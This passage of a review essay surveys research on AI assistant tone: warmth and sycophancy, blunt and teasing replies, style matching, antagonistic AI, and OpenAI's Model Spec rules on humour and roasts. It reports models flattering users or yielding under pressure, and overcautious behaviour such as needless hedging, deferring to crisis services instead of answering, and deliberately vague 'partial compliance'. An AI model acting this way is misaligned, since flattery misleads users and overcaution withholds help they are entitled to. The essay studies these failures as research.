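Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that training on these conversations itself causes much of the damage. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm versions of them. The original replies did about as much harm as the warm ones, and sometimes more. The small Llama model's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either version. A DeepSeek model's trivia score fell from 49 to 35 per cent with the original replies, but only to 44 per cent with the warm ones.

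The two results are compatible, because Shi and colleagues trained models of about eight billion parameters on roughly ten times as many conversations, and Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that their smallest model was the easiest to damage. The cold versions of the larger models held up well after training on the same conversations, so the conversations alone can't explain why the warm versions did worse. But a cold style might prevent some mistakes. Training the larger models on the original replies, with the tone unchanged, would separate the two explanations.

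Shi and colleagues' second experiment is less favourable to warmth than their title suggests. They built two versions of a smaller training set, with 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Every reply was warm in one version, while the tone in the other depended on the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm where users might expect agreement, and warm for emotional support. They tested honesty by comparing each model's answers under pressure with its stated belief when asked separately.

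| Model | Honesty before training | Warm everywhere | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, although their scores on questions about common misconceptions barely changed. The warm models seem to have kept their knowledge but become less likely to stick to it under pressure. Models with a varied tone were more honest than the uniformly warm ones in every case, but two of the three were still less honest than before. The experiment had no version with an unchanged tone this time, and the honesty test had only 125 questions.

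Varying the tone did not eliminate sycophancy either. On a separate test, the small Llama model gave non-sycophantic answers only 3.7 per cent of the time before training and 9.6 per cent afterwards. Even this improvement may not come from tone alone, because the firm examples may have taught the model to disagree as well as to sound firm.

The studies also differ on emotional messages. Shi and colleagues found that adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks made models more honest under pressure, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models. In Shi and colleagues' study, however, the emotional remarks also lowered the original Llama model's score on medical reasoning from 43 to 29 per cent, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering.

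An experiment with personas provides further evidence that warmth and agreement are linked but separable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had 13 models play characters who varied in agreeableness. In nine models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with correlations as high as 0.87. The other four did not show this pattern, and in one, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters tended to be less sycophantic.

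### Longer conversations with newer models

Most of these experiments used older or smaller models, and many tested a single reply. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 in conversations of five user messages and five replies. Another language model played the user, adapting its arguments to what the assistant wrote. In a typical case, a team lead wants to file a complaint accusing a colleague of deliberately missing a deadline, but has no evidence that the colleague did so on purpose. When the assistant points this out, the user might say, "I need you to take my side."

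Pulipaka and colleagues scored sycophancy separately from how well the assistant responded to the user's feelings and choices. An assistant could fail on the second measure by ignoring the team lead's frustration, exaggerating it into trauma, or insisting on a decision that belonged to the user. A language model did the scoring, and it agreed with human judges about as well as they agreed with each other.

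Pulipaka and colleagues found that, with an ordinary prompt, the models they tested were sycophantic in 26.2 to 64.4 per cent of conversations designed to test for sycophancy. They made these scenarios difficult, so everyday rates are probably lower. Of the failures they cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so an assistant that corrects the user once may still give in when the user insists.

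The models showed no simple trade-off between sycophancy and coldness. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 26.2 per cent, but mishandled the user's feelings or choices in 26.4 per cent of the conversations that tested for this. GPT-6 Astra had a similar rate of sycophancy, 27.4 per cent, but mishandled the user's feelings or choices in only 0.9 per cent of those conversations.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a prompt that put accuracy first, and another that asked for truth and warmth together. Two of the models show how much the instructions mattered:

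| Model and type of failure | Ordinary prompt | Accuracy first | Truth and warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | 64.4% | 7.4% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash: mishandled feelings or choices | 5.5% | 41.8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | 27.4% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra: mishandled feelings or choices | 0.9% | 15.5% | 0.9% or less |

The accuracy-first prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models but also made them all worse at responding to the user. A shorter accuracy prompt had the same side effect in three of four models, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth had it in two, so the original prompt's wording was not the only cause.

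### Is a blunt assistant more honest?

The evidence is mixed on whether a blunt or rude assistant is more trustworthy than a flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models made fewer mistakes than the warm ones, but two of the three were about as accurate as the originals. Removing warmth seems to have avoided a loss of accuracy more often than it produced a gain. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, most models were less sycophantic when playing less agreeable characters, but refusing to flatter someone is easier than giving them a correct answer.

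These experiments also tested coldness or disagreeableness, which differ from rudeness. "This code is garbage" is ruder than the blunt "Line 40 is wrong", but it doesn't show the user where to look or what to fix. A rude persona could add insults to its criticism without finding any more faults, and none of the experiments compared the accuracy of a rude assistant with that of a plain one.

Yoon and colleagues' model gives a reason to distrust harshness. It predicts that a speaker who wants to look honest will be more negative than one who simply wants to inform, because the first speaker has to avoid anything that might sound like kindness. A critic with a reputation for bluntness might therefore call a decent poem bad. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a whole group could become too critical this way, as each member tries to appear informative. An assistant told to be "brutally honest" could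 make the same mistake if it learned to imitate such critics.

A blunt assistant can also flatter. If someone describes a quarrel with their manager and asks for the brutal truth, the assistant might reply, "Your manager is an idiot. Quit." This sounds fearless, but the assistant has taken the user's side after hearing only one account. Cheng and colleagues found that a neutral tone did not weaken the effect of agreement, and participants often called sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest". A harsh reply might be even more convincing, because people don't expect flattery to sound harsh.

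Telling a model not to be sycophantic can cause other errors. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested models on questions that included a user's mistaken belief. An instruction against sycophancy reduced some kinds of error by up to 6.5 percentage points. But the instruction turned about a fifth of DeepSeek's and Doubao's correct answers into expressions of uncertainty when they answered without reasoning.

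A model may also become stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure often made them less likely to change their answers when the user had real evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues also looked for this failure but did not find it in any of the 16 sets of conversations they ran with the ordinary and accuracy-first prompts. So instructions may be less likely to cause stubbornness in newer models than the methods in the other study, which included further training. If a user can show that line 40 was fine and a library update caused the crash, a good assistant should agree immediately.

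### Tact and truth together

Defenders of tact can reply that a considerate person often tells the truth without hurting anyone. The results of Pulipaka and colleagues' third prompt support them. This prompt combined the accuracy-first prompt's rules about holding a position under pressure with instructions to show proportionate warmth and recognise what the user had shared. It cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models tested, without increasing the rate at which they failed to respond properly to the user.

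Some of the conflict remained, as the accuracy-first prompt still produced less sycophancy in every model, by 5 to 18 percentage points. Because the two prompts shared many rules, this gap is a rough estimate of how much the added warmth increased sycophancy, although other differences in wording may have contributed. Pulipaka and colleagues adjusted the third prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring system, so it may work less well elsewhere.

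Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Models may learn from ordinary human conversation to associate sounding kind with giving in, and these examples could break that link. An assistant trained this way might tell the user with the crashing program, "Three crashes would annoy anyone. The change to line 40 is causing them, and restoring the old variable name should fix it." If the user insists that the assistant broke the program, the assistant can acknowledge their frustration again but should still say that the fault is in line 40.

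## How do people react to an assistant that is blunt, teases or talks as they do?

A user may ignore an accurate correction because of the assistant's tone. Researchers usually study the effects of tone by having people talk to a chatbot and then asking what they thought of it. The answers may cover how much people liked, trusted or relied on the chatbot, and a tone that increases one of these may not increase the others.

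People like an assistant if they enjoy using it and would do so again. They trust it if they expect it to be right or to act in their interest. They rely on it appropriately if they follow its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones accepts 70 per cent of each. The user accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If a more charming manner raises acceptance to 90 per cent, the user accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The user now trusts the assistant more but is no better at spotting its mistakes.

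Most of the experiments on teasing and bluntness measured liking or mood. A few came close to measuring trust, but none discussed here tested whether people could tell an assistant's good answers from its bad ones.

### Companies that tease their customers

The largest set of studies on teasing by something other than a person is in *Brand Teasing*, where Oba, Howe and Fitzsimons report eleven studies of why customers might enjoy being teased by a brand. The American fast-food chain Wendy's, for example, held a "National Roast Day" in 2018 and another in 2019, when it made fun of people who wrote to it on Twitter. It told one young customer to "quit trying to model for Teen Vogue".

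In the first study, about 1,500 people rated 311 of the replies that Wendy's posted on Roast Day in 2019. Replies that seemed more teasing drew more responses, retweets and favourites, even after allowing for how funny they were and how many followers the target had. On ordinary days in January 2020, teasing still went with more retweets and favourites, though its link with responses narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures measure attention, which differs from liking, since people may share a tease because they enjoy seeing a stranger mocked. The targets on Roast Day had also asked to be roasted.

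Oba and colleagues then ran experiments with invented adverts. In one, 485 people under 25 saw an advert for a smoothie company, Booster Juice. A funny version described the juice as "constantly refreshing, like your Instagram feed", while a teasing version ended "like you with your crush's Instagram feed". Participants rated how human the company seemed on a scale from 1 to 7, and the tease averaged 3.24, the joke 2.75 and a plain advert 2.45. They also felt the strongest personal connection to the company after the tease, although its lead over the joke was small and not quite statistically significant.

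Oba and colleagues attribute the effect to people being used to teasing from other people but not from a business. When a company teases them, they draw on what they know about humans to interpret it, so the company seems more like a person. That makes it easier to feel close to the company, but the company can also seem like a bully.

Swapping two adjectives in a Pizza Hut advert was enough to stop a tease from increasing people's sense of connection. Some of the 1,392 participants read about "a cheap date that's almost as cheesy as you are", while others read the swapped version, which called the customer cheap. Both teases made Pizza Hut seem more human than a joke that teased nobody. But people's sense of connection averaged 2.91 after the gentle tease, compared with 2.68 after the joke and 2.61 after the harsher tease.

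Another experiment used the same wording about two different groups. A clothes shop promised "savings as big as you are", and participants learned that it catered either for tall people or for plus-size people. They then described the shop by choosing one word from each of five sets, such as "direct", "confident" or "cocky". On average they chose 0.96 unflattering words for the shop for tall people and 2.36 for the plus-size shop. This fits the finding by Kruger and colleagues that teases about appearance are received especially badly, and it shows that the wording alone isn't enough to judge whether a tease is safe.

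People take teasing better from friends than from strangers, but a gentle tease in an advert worked about as well for an invented pizza brand as for Pizza Hut. This result may not hold for an assistant teasing a new user, because an advert that calls its readers cheesy addresses everyone at once and knows nothing about them. An assistant has read the user's code and perhaps their worries about it, so its teases can be accurate, and they are aimed at that user alone.

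### Jokes after a mistake

*Exploring Humor as a Repair Strategy during Communication Breakdowns with Voice Assistants* (Clausen, Kyhn and colleagues, 2023) tested jokes as a way for an assistant to recover from a mistake. Thirty people asked an Amazon Alexa speaker for music and podcasts, while a researcher secretly controlled its replies and made it mishear half of the requests. The speaker then asked the person to repeat the request, either plainly or with a joke in one of four styles: affiliative (friendly wordplay and banter), aggressive (ridicule and sarcasm), self-enhancing (making light of a setback by talking itself up) or self-defeating (making itself the butt of the joke).

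Every participant tried all five versions and rated each from 1 to 5:

| Version | Likeability | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | 4.08 | 3.66 |
| No humour | 3.89 | 4.07 |
| Self-enhancing | 3.89 | 3.53 |
| Self-defeating | 3.52 | 2.95 |
| Aggressive | 2.76 | 2.99 |

Nineteen of the 30 participants thought the aggressive version was the funniest, yet they liked it least. When asked which version they would use in future, 13 chose the one without humour and 11 chose the affiliative one.

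Perceived intelligence is the closest of these measures to trust, and self-mockery scored as badly on it as mockery of the user. A speaker that mishears someone and then jokes about its own failings may confirm that it isn't very good. An assistant that answers "you useless toaster" with a joke about being a toaster runs the same risk, unless it also finds the bug the user wanted fixed.

Most participants were computer science students in Denmark, where Clausen and colleagues suggest people may be especially fond of sarcasm. The joking versions also gave longer answers, which several participants complained about, so people may have preferred the plain version partly because its answers were shorter. Clausen and colleagues had expected people to prefer an assistant that shared their sense of humour, but found no clear sign that they did.

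A larger experiment with typed conversation gave similar results. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026), 172 people asked a chatbot for film recommendations. Each person used one of five versions: aggressive, affiliative, self-defeating, serious, or GPT-4o with no instructions about personality. Satisfaction averaged 2.77 for the aggressive chatbot, 3.51 for the affiliative one, 3.69 for the serious one and 3.68 for unmodified GPT-4o. The aggressive chatbot also gave people less of a sense that someone was there with them than the affiliative one did. Ratings of enjoyment did not differ significantly.

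Dregger and colleagues defined aggressive humour as sarcasm or teasing without enough thought for its effect on the user. This makes their chatbot closer to the advert that called customers cheap than to the one that called them cheesy. The two chatbot experiments are therefore evidence against mockery, but they provide much less evidence about gentle teasing. Friendly humour did no harm in either experiment, but it wasn't clearly better than no humour, perhaps because people who want a song or a film mainly want the assistant to find it.

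### Blunt advice

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested bluntness without jokes or insults, in a setting where people often resist being told the truth. They asked 158 people in the United States to imagine being tempted to break a resolution to change a habit, for example by ordering fast food despite having high blood pressure. A chatbot then tried to talk them out of giving in.

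The direct chatbot told people what they should not do and what they should do instead. The polite one made suggestions, such as "have you considered trying a lighter meal". The third pretended to let its real opinion slip and then corrected itself, for example by calling a planned purchase "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV". Participants rated the replies from 1 to 7 and described in their own words what they would now do.

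| Measure | Direct | Polite | Slip of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Feeling that their freedom was threatened | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers that described changing course | 11% | 33% | 22% |

Reactance is the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. Most people who used the direct chatbot described ignoring its advice or wanting to do the opposite, even though average anger was low with all three chatbots. One participant knew the chatbot was right but said it made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", so its tone led them to reject good advice.

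The experiment measured feelings and stated intentions about an imaginary choice. The advice was always sensible, so the results can't show whether politeness helps people choose well or just makes them easier to persuade. A polite chatbot might have been just as persuasive if it had recommended the fast food.

Being blunt is also different from being bossy. "You should not buy a new larger television" is an order about how to live, whereas "Line 40 is wrong" is a statement about a program. The direct chatbot gave orders without reasons, while the polite one sometimes mentioned a benefit. Cox and colleagues describe research by Carpenter and Pascual in which people made a direct request and then added that the listener was free to refuse. Listeners found this less threatening than a purely direct or a polite request, and complied more often. An assistant might get a similar benefit by saying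 "Line 40 is causing the crash. Whether to restore the old version is up to you."

Some participants found the polite chatbot bland, scripted or patronising, and one felt that it had told them what it "thought" they wanted to hear. The slips reminded some people of a sarcastic friend holding them to their word, but others felt shamed, and one doubted that anything worded so oddly could be reliable.

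That last comment is about trust, which Cox and colleagues did not measure directly. They cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which people trusted chatbots with an authoritative style more than those without one. A confident tone could therefore make up for some of the irritation that bluntness causes. It could also make people trust wrong answers more, unless the assistant sounded confident only when it had good grounds.

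Impoliteness can also motivate people. In an experiment by Rea and colleagues, which Cox and colleagues summarise, a robot encouraged people to exercise. Participants found the polite robot friendly but sometimes insincere, while the impolite one made them feel more competitive and exercise harder. Someone exercising already knows what to do and only needs to try harder, unlike a programmer who can't find a bug.

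### Rude machines and refusals

*Does it matter who is rude?* (Ludlage, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether people shrug off rudeness from a machine. Its 104 participants chatted with GPT-5 mini for about four minutes, and half of them believed they were talking to another person. The chatbot was polite to some and rude to others, but Ludlage's instructions ruled out slurs and threats.

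Rudeness made people more irritated and angry, and whether they thought it came from a human or a bot made no significant difference. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, but the results don't suggest that users are immune to a machine's insults. The rude chatbot also challenged what people said, while the polite one kept to light topics such as hobbies, so disagreement may have caused some of the anger. Ludlage measured only emotions, so people who were annoyed may still have believed what the chatbot told them.

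Assistants often refuse requests, and a refusal is a face-threatening act. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as a request for classic jokes that the user might want to turn against a minority. Some replies were flat refusals ("I can't answer that"), others gave a reason, and others offered help with something safer. A fourth kind, which Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance, gave general information but left out the useful details, without mentioning a refusal.

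Partial compliance reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusal. Participants' ratings depended mostly on whether the reply matched their expectations, and hardly at all on whether they had been given an innocent or malicious motive. They liked full answers best, even when playing someone who meant harm.

Zheng and colleagues asked about satisfaction, frustration, perceived openness and willingness to use the assistant again, but not about what people believed afterwards. Partial compliance is deliberately vague, so a user who asks about a medicine and gets a cooperative-sounding answer without specifics may conclude that nothing more specific is known. A reply such as "I can't give doses, but a pharmacist can" is less smooth, but the user learns that the information exists and where to get it. The replies in the study also differed in how much information they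 gave, not just in wording, so some of the advantage of partial compliance probably came from the extra information.

### Talking as the user does

People who talk to each other often start to sound alike. Communication accommodation theory, which *Mind the Style* (2026) summarises, describes how speakers adjust their words, grammar and delivery to show closeness or distance. For example, a doctor may avoid jargon to speak more like a patient, while a teenager may use more slang to sound less like a parent.

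Researchers have also seen users copy a chatbot's pronouns, emotional expressions and sentence structure, but usually only some of these features at a time. An assistant may build rapport if its tone fits what users expect, and may make them less cooperative if it doesn't. Someone who expects a bank's assistant to be formal could be put off by slang even if they use it themselves.

*An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants liked whichever conversational agent talked as they did. The experiment used the linguist Deborah Tannen's distinction between people who talk fast and overlap with others and people who talk more slowly and leave more room. Neither style was better for an agent overall.

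The same paper describes research on word choice and trust. Pairs of people who trusted each other more repeated more of each other's words, but pairs who used negative words in similar ways trusted each other less. Trust may have shaped word choice rather than the reverse, but the result is still a reason to be careful about what an assistant copies. If a user calls a piece of code "the parser", the assistant can safely do the same, but it has less to gain from repeating "useless".

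Matching a user's pace and vocabulary is fairly neutral. Slang, dialect and swearing are more closely tied to a person's identity and the groups they belong to, and an assistant has a weak claim to belong to any group of people. A user who writes in Scots and gets Scots back might feel welcome, or might feel that a machine was doing an impression of them. Swearing is less tied to particular groups, so an assistant that joins in may be less likely to come across as mimicking the user, although it can still seem to be trying too hard.

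Some of the chatbot experiments suggest how imitation can go wrong. One of Cox and colleagues' participants was annoyed that the chatbot with the slips was "trying so hard to convey a human emotion and speech habit" instead of being useful. In a second experiment by Dregger and colleagues, 88 people watched videos of a chatbot helping a customer return a parcel. To make one version seem unprofessional, the designers drew on a list of cues that included nicknames, exaggerated internet slang, affectionate emojis, blaming the user and apologising too much. Viewers rated that version 2.37 for professionalism, compared with 4.36 for ordinary GPT-4o, but the difference can't be attributed to the slang alone.

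Matching the user's tone becomes riskier when the user is hostile. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments online, in the hope of getting them to reflect. About a fifth of the conversations involved trolling or hostility, including swearing at the chatbot. The chatbots usually stayed calm, which sometimes brought the conversation back on course, but many people gave up. When the researchers then tried a more conversational approach, the share of hostile conversations fell from 29 to 11 per cent, and the share in which the person showed some reflection rose from 12 to 34 per cent.

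The two approaches ran at different times, so something else may also have changed. No chatbot returned the insults. But the improvement suggests that an assistant can sound less formal with a hostile user without becoming hostile.

### The case for antagonistic AI

*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) questions the assumption behind all of this, that an unpleasant assistant is a failure. It argues that developers have come to equate a good assistant with a polite and servile one, although people often seek out opposition because it does them good. For example, companies appoint devil's advocates, and therapists expose patients to what they fear. The paper therefore proposes exploring AI systems that are disagreeable, confrontational or rude on purpose.

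The researchers first tried such systems on themselves. One system, called Debbie Downer, harshly criticised any idea it was given, and one researcher found it helpful enough to keep using at work. Another researcher described a personal difficulty and got a flippant reply saying, in effect, that they had better things to think about. The researcher put down the phone and got on with something else. Ordinary GPT-4 had offered sympathy and a list of suggestions, which kept the researcher reading but didn't relieve the distress. In the experiments, Meta's Llama 2 also replied that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea".

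Cai and colleagues then held a two-hour workshop with 17 people, most of whom had some background in computer science. Participants described existing assistants in terms such as "customer service", "very HR" and "kindergarten teacher". They listed the opposite qualities, and five teams designed imaginary products around them. One product would interrupt people about to overspend on takeaways. Another would play hostile relatives so that young LGBTQ+ people could rehearse coming out.

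From this work Cai and colleagues distinguish three types of antagonism, which can overlap:

- **Adversarial:** the system tries to beat the user, as an opponent in a game does.
- **Argumentative:** it opposes the user's ideas, beliefs or values.
- **Personal:** it attacks the user's behaviour, appearance or character.

They suggest that antagonism might build resilience, provide catharsis, entertain, promote growth, prompt self-reflection, strengthen and diversify ideas, or bring people together through a shared ordeal.

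These benefits depend on consent, context and framing. Consent means that users choose the antagonism knowing what it will be like, and can stop it at once. It covers only what they agreed to, so someone who wants their ideas attacked has not agreed to insults about their identity. Context includes the user's mood and circumstances, since a joke that helped one day may hurt on another. Framing gives the hostility a purpose or a story, as when the user knows that the assistant is playing a hostile relative in a rehearsal. Cai and colleagues also recommend a conversation afterwards to help people deal with anything upsetting.

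Cai and colleagues argue for research into antagonism but did not test whether it works. Their evidence is their own experiences and the ideas of a small group of people who were mostly enthusiastic about technology. When they asked GPT-4 to attack their draft as harshly as it could, the output included the criticisms that they had too little evidence for the benefits and had not taken the ethics seriously enough. They revised the paper in response.

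Experiments on mockery and rudeness test the proposal only indirectly, because the people who talked to Clausen's speaker, Dregger's film adviser or Ludlage's chatbot had not asked for abuse. Their reactions show what happens without the consent that Cai and colleagues require. However, the votes for the aggressive speaker as the funniest support the claim about entertainment. Roast Day comes closer to meeting the conditions, since people asked Wendy's to insult them and the event's name made clear how to take the insults. But retweet counts can't show whether anyone became more resilient. Cox and colleagues' slips were a small test of whether antagonism prompts reflection, and the results were mixed, with some people glad to be called out and others upset.

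A harder question for the proposal is whether the rudeness adds anything to the disagreement. Debbie Downer may have been useful because it found real weaknesses in the researcher's ideas, in which case a civil critic would have been just as useful. Cai and colleagues suggest that humour made harsh criticism easier to take, which is possible but would also apply to a gentle joke. Researchers could test whether rudeness helps with volunteers who had asked for tough criticism of a proposal. Everyone would get the same list of faults, some real and some invented, in either plain or insulting language. If the insults helped, the people who received them would correct more of the real faults without giving in to more of the invented ones.

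## What do developers tell their assistants about humour and tone?

Cai and colleagues would allow an antagonistic assistant only with the user's consent. Developers have already had to decide who may make an assistant rude, and some publish their rules. OpenAI's are in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 edition included detailed guidance on tone (OpenAI, 2025). A year later, the company reorganised the document and dropped most of its style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). The older rules are still worth examining because they include examples of good and bad replies.

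### Who can change the tone

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The 2025 edition had five:

| Level | What can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in the conversation | No insults aimed at protected groups |
| System | Only OpenAI | Speak in the preset voice |
| Developer | Root or system rules, or the company that built the product | A company asks for formal replies |
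| User | An explicit instruction from the user or the company | No lies, flattery or gratuitous abuse |
| Guideline | An instruction or a hint | A professional manner |

The difference between the last two levels matters most for banter. If a user asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even though the user never mentioned swearing. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so only an explicit instruction can change it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Requiring an explicit instruction means the user knows when the assistant is no longer trying to be truthful.

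A user who types "Third crash in a row, you useless toaster" has given the assistant a reason to be less formal, but not a reason to accept blame for a crash that the user's own change to line 40 caused. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). In this case, "you broke my program" would be such a premise.

OpenAI's honesty rule allows jokes. When a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article, OpenAI wants the assistant to supply them, because nobody expects them to be true. The rule does forbid white lies, so if a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant should not promise that she will.

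### From "Hello" to "yooooooooo"

OpenAI wanted its assistant, by default, to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and to write replies that a user could show to a teacher or doctor. A one-word greeting was enough to change that tone. If a user typed "Hello.", the right reply was "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and "Yo! What's up?" was a violation. If the user typed "yooooooooo", "Yo! What's up?" was right and the more formal reply was a violation.

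Swearing was acceptable only in "clearly appropriate contexts". In the example, a user asks for rap lyrics about cats with the same swear word in every line, and the assistant should write them. But the rapper, like the pirate, is a part that the user has asked the assistant to play. Neither example covers a user who just swears about a bug, so it is unclear whether the assistant may answer "that's a hell of a bug".

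The rules for speech were stricter. In a voice conversation, the assistant should not change its accent unless the user explicitly asks. For example, it should not adopt a Nepalese accent just because the user asks about Mount Everest. Copying an accent carries the same risk as copying a user's dialect.

OpenAI also asked for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit", and for friendliness without "therapy speak". In one example, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. OpenAI rejects a reply that lectures the teenager about consequences, and another that calls parents "such drama" and suggests sneaking out of the window. The second matches the teenager's tone well but gives bad advice.

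Two other examples concern jokes about the assistant itself. When a user says they are a bit sad and asks how the assistant is, OpenAI rejects the reply that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down, on the grounds that the assistant is pretending to have feelings. Yet when a user writes, "Don't tell the others but you're my favorite AI", OpenAI approves of "Your secret's safe with me!" and rejects a reminder that the assistant is only a language model. Few users would take either joke literally. A better objection to the cosmic ray joke is that the assistant joked about itself when the user was sad.

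Several rules discouraged a deferential style. OpenAI told the assistant to avoid excessive hedging and to apologise only once in a given context. When users ask for criticism, it should act as a "firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. For example, it can enjoy a user's haiku about a late-night McDonald's meal, but it should mention that the poem doesn't follow the traditional five-seven-five syllable pattern.

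### Insults on request

The 2025 edition told the assistant not to engage in "gratuitous abuse, harassment, or negativity toward individuals" unless explicitly instructed to. Because this was a user-level default, a user could not remove it just by being rude. An assistant following it could adopt the casual tone of the toaster remark but not insult the user in return.

OpenAI allows its models to insult a user who asks for it. In its example, a short, balding computer science professor writes "Roast me". The approved reply makes fun of the professor's height and says that set theory will do for counting the remaining hairs, while a refusal is marked as a violation. In March 2026, OpenAI repeated that a model should "generally" put a request for a roast ahead of the policy against abuse.

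The word "generally" allows for exceptions. If the professor made the same request to a bank's assistant, and the bank had asked for formal replies, the bank's instruction would take precedence. OpenAI also applies additional safeguards to users under 18. No user can override the root-level ban on hateful content about race, religion, disability and other protected characteristics.

That ban makes some friendly requests hard to judge. Suppose a wheelchair user asks for a roast that includes jokes about the wheelchair. OpenAI describes the professor's roast as based on "non-protected characteristics", which suggests caution about the wheelchair jokes. But the user is the only target, and refusing would deny disabled people the kind of joke the professor got. Abuse filters create a similar problem when they flag the mock insults that some LGBTQ people exchange.

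The professor also supplied the topics, height and hair. Kruger and colleagues found that targets rated teases about appearance worst of all, but this target invited them. OpenAI's example doesn't show whether the assistant could have gone on to joke about the professor's marriage, or whether the next message should contain another insult.

People who are not in the conversation get more protection. When a user complains, "I hate my coworker. He types so slow," OpenAI prefers sympathy with the user's frustration and rejects a sarcastic reply about what a genius the coworker must be, though a friend might well join in. The user has complained about the coworker but hasn't asked the assistant to insult him.

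A guideline also discouraged unrequested remarks about the user, even kind ones. For example, an assistant asked about the weather should not say that the day is perfect for someone with the user's sense of style. Because this was only a guideline, a user who starts teasing might override it without saying so.

A gentle tease such as "The toaster didn't edit line 40" is therefore hard to classify. The user's own teasing could make it acceptable if it counts as a personal comment, but the user would have to request it if it counts as gratuitous negativity. OpenAI's examples cover clear insults and an out-of-place compliment, but most banter falls somewhere between them.

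### How often do the models comply?

OpenAI's models don't always follow the Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six of them on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, o3 80 per cent, GPT-5 Instant 82 per cent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent. The two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84 and 87 per cent.

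These figures are very weak evidence of how models handle humour. There are fewer than three conversations for each part of the Spec, and rules about wit and roasts make up a small fraction of it, so a model could fail every test of humour and still score well overall. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise.

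The scoring method also suits some rules better than others. GPT-5 Thinking graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and only replies with a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. This works well for one of the published examples, in which a bot must reply with a single haiku whatever the user asks, because compliance is easy to check. Judging whether a joke suits the user's mood is harder, because models are less reliable at predicting how listeners will react. A slightly misjudged joke that scored 5 would also count the same as a cruel one that scored 1.

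Guo and Wolfe checked their grading instructions against human judgments of sample replies. But when teasing goes wrong, it usually does so over several turns, for example when an assistant keeps joking after the user has stopped enjoying it. They plan to add longer conversations, among other things.

### Fewer rules, more judgement

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

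Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions of OpenAI's Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. A hint is still enough to override a guideline, while overriding a user-level principle still takes an explicit instruction. But OpenAI removed the sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that these were never matters of style. The objection has some force, since an assistant's affection for people affects which jokes it makes as well as how it words them.

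A general value can cover cases nobody thought to write down, such as a user who swears cheerfully about a bug, but it also makes the assistant's behaviour harder to predict. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had defended specific rules partly because they make models more predictable, though it added that capable models need some of them less. A user who gets an unwelcome joke can point to the "yooooooooo" example and argue that the assistant broke a rule. Showing that it broke a social norm is harder, particularly when norms for teasing differ between Britain and parts of the United States.

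New guidance on context may matter more for banter than the missing style rules. It covers how a model should use past chats and memories, and Mowshowitz summarises it as adjusting to what the model knows about a user without overgeneralising. An assistant that remembers months of friendly insults has much better evidence of how "you useless toaster" is meant than one that receives it as a first message. Even so, someone who enjoyed being teased on Friday may not want it on Monday. Judging that would be a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases.

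### One character in many tones

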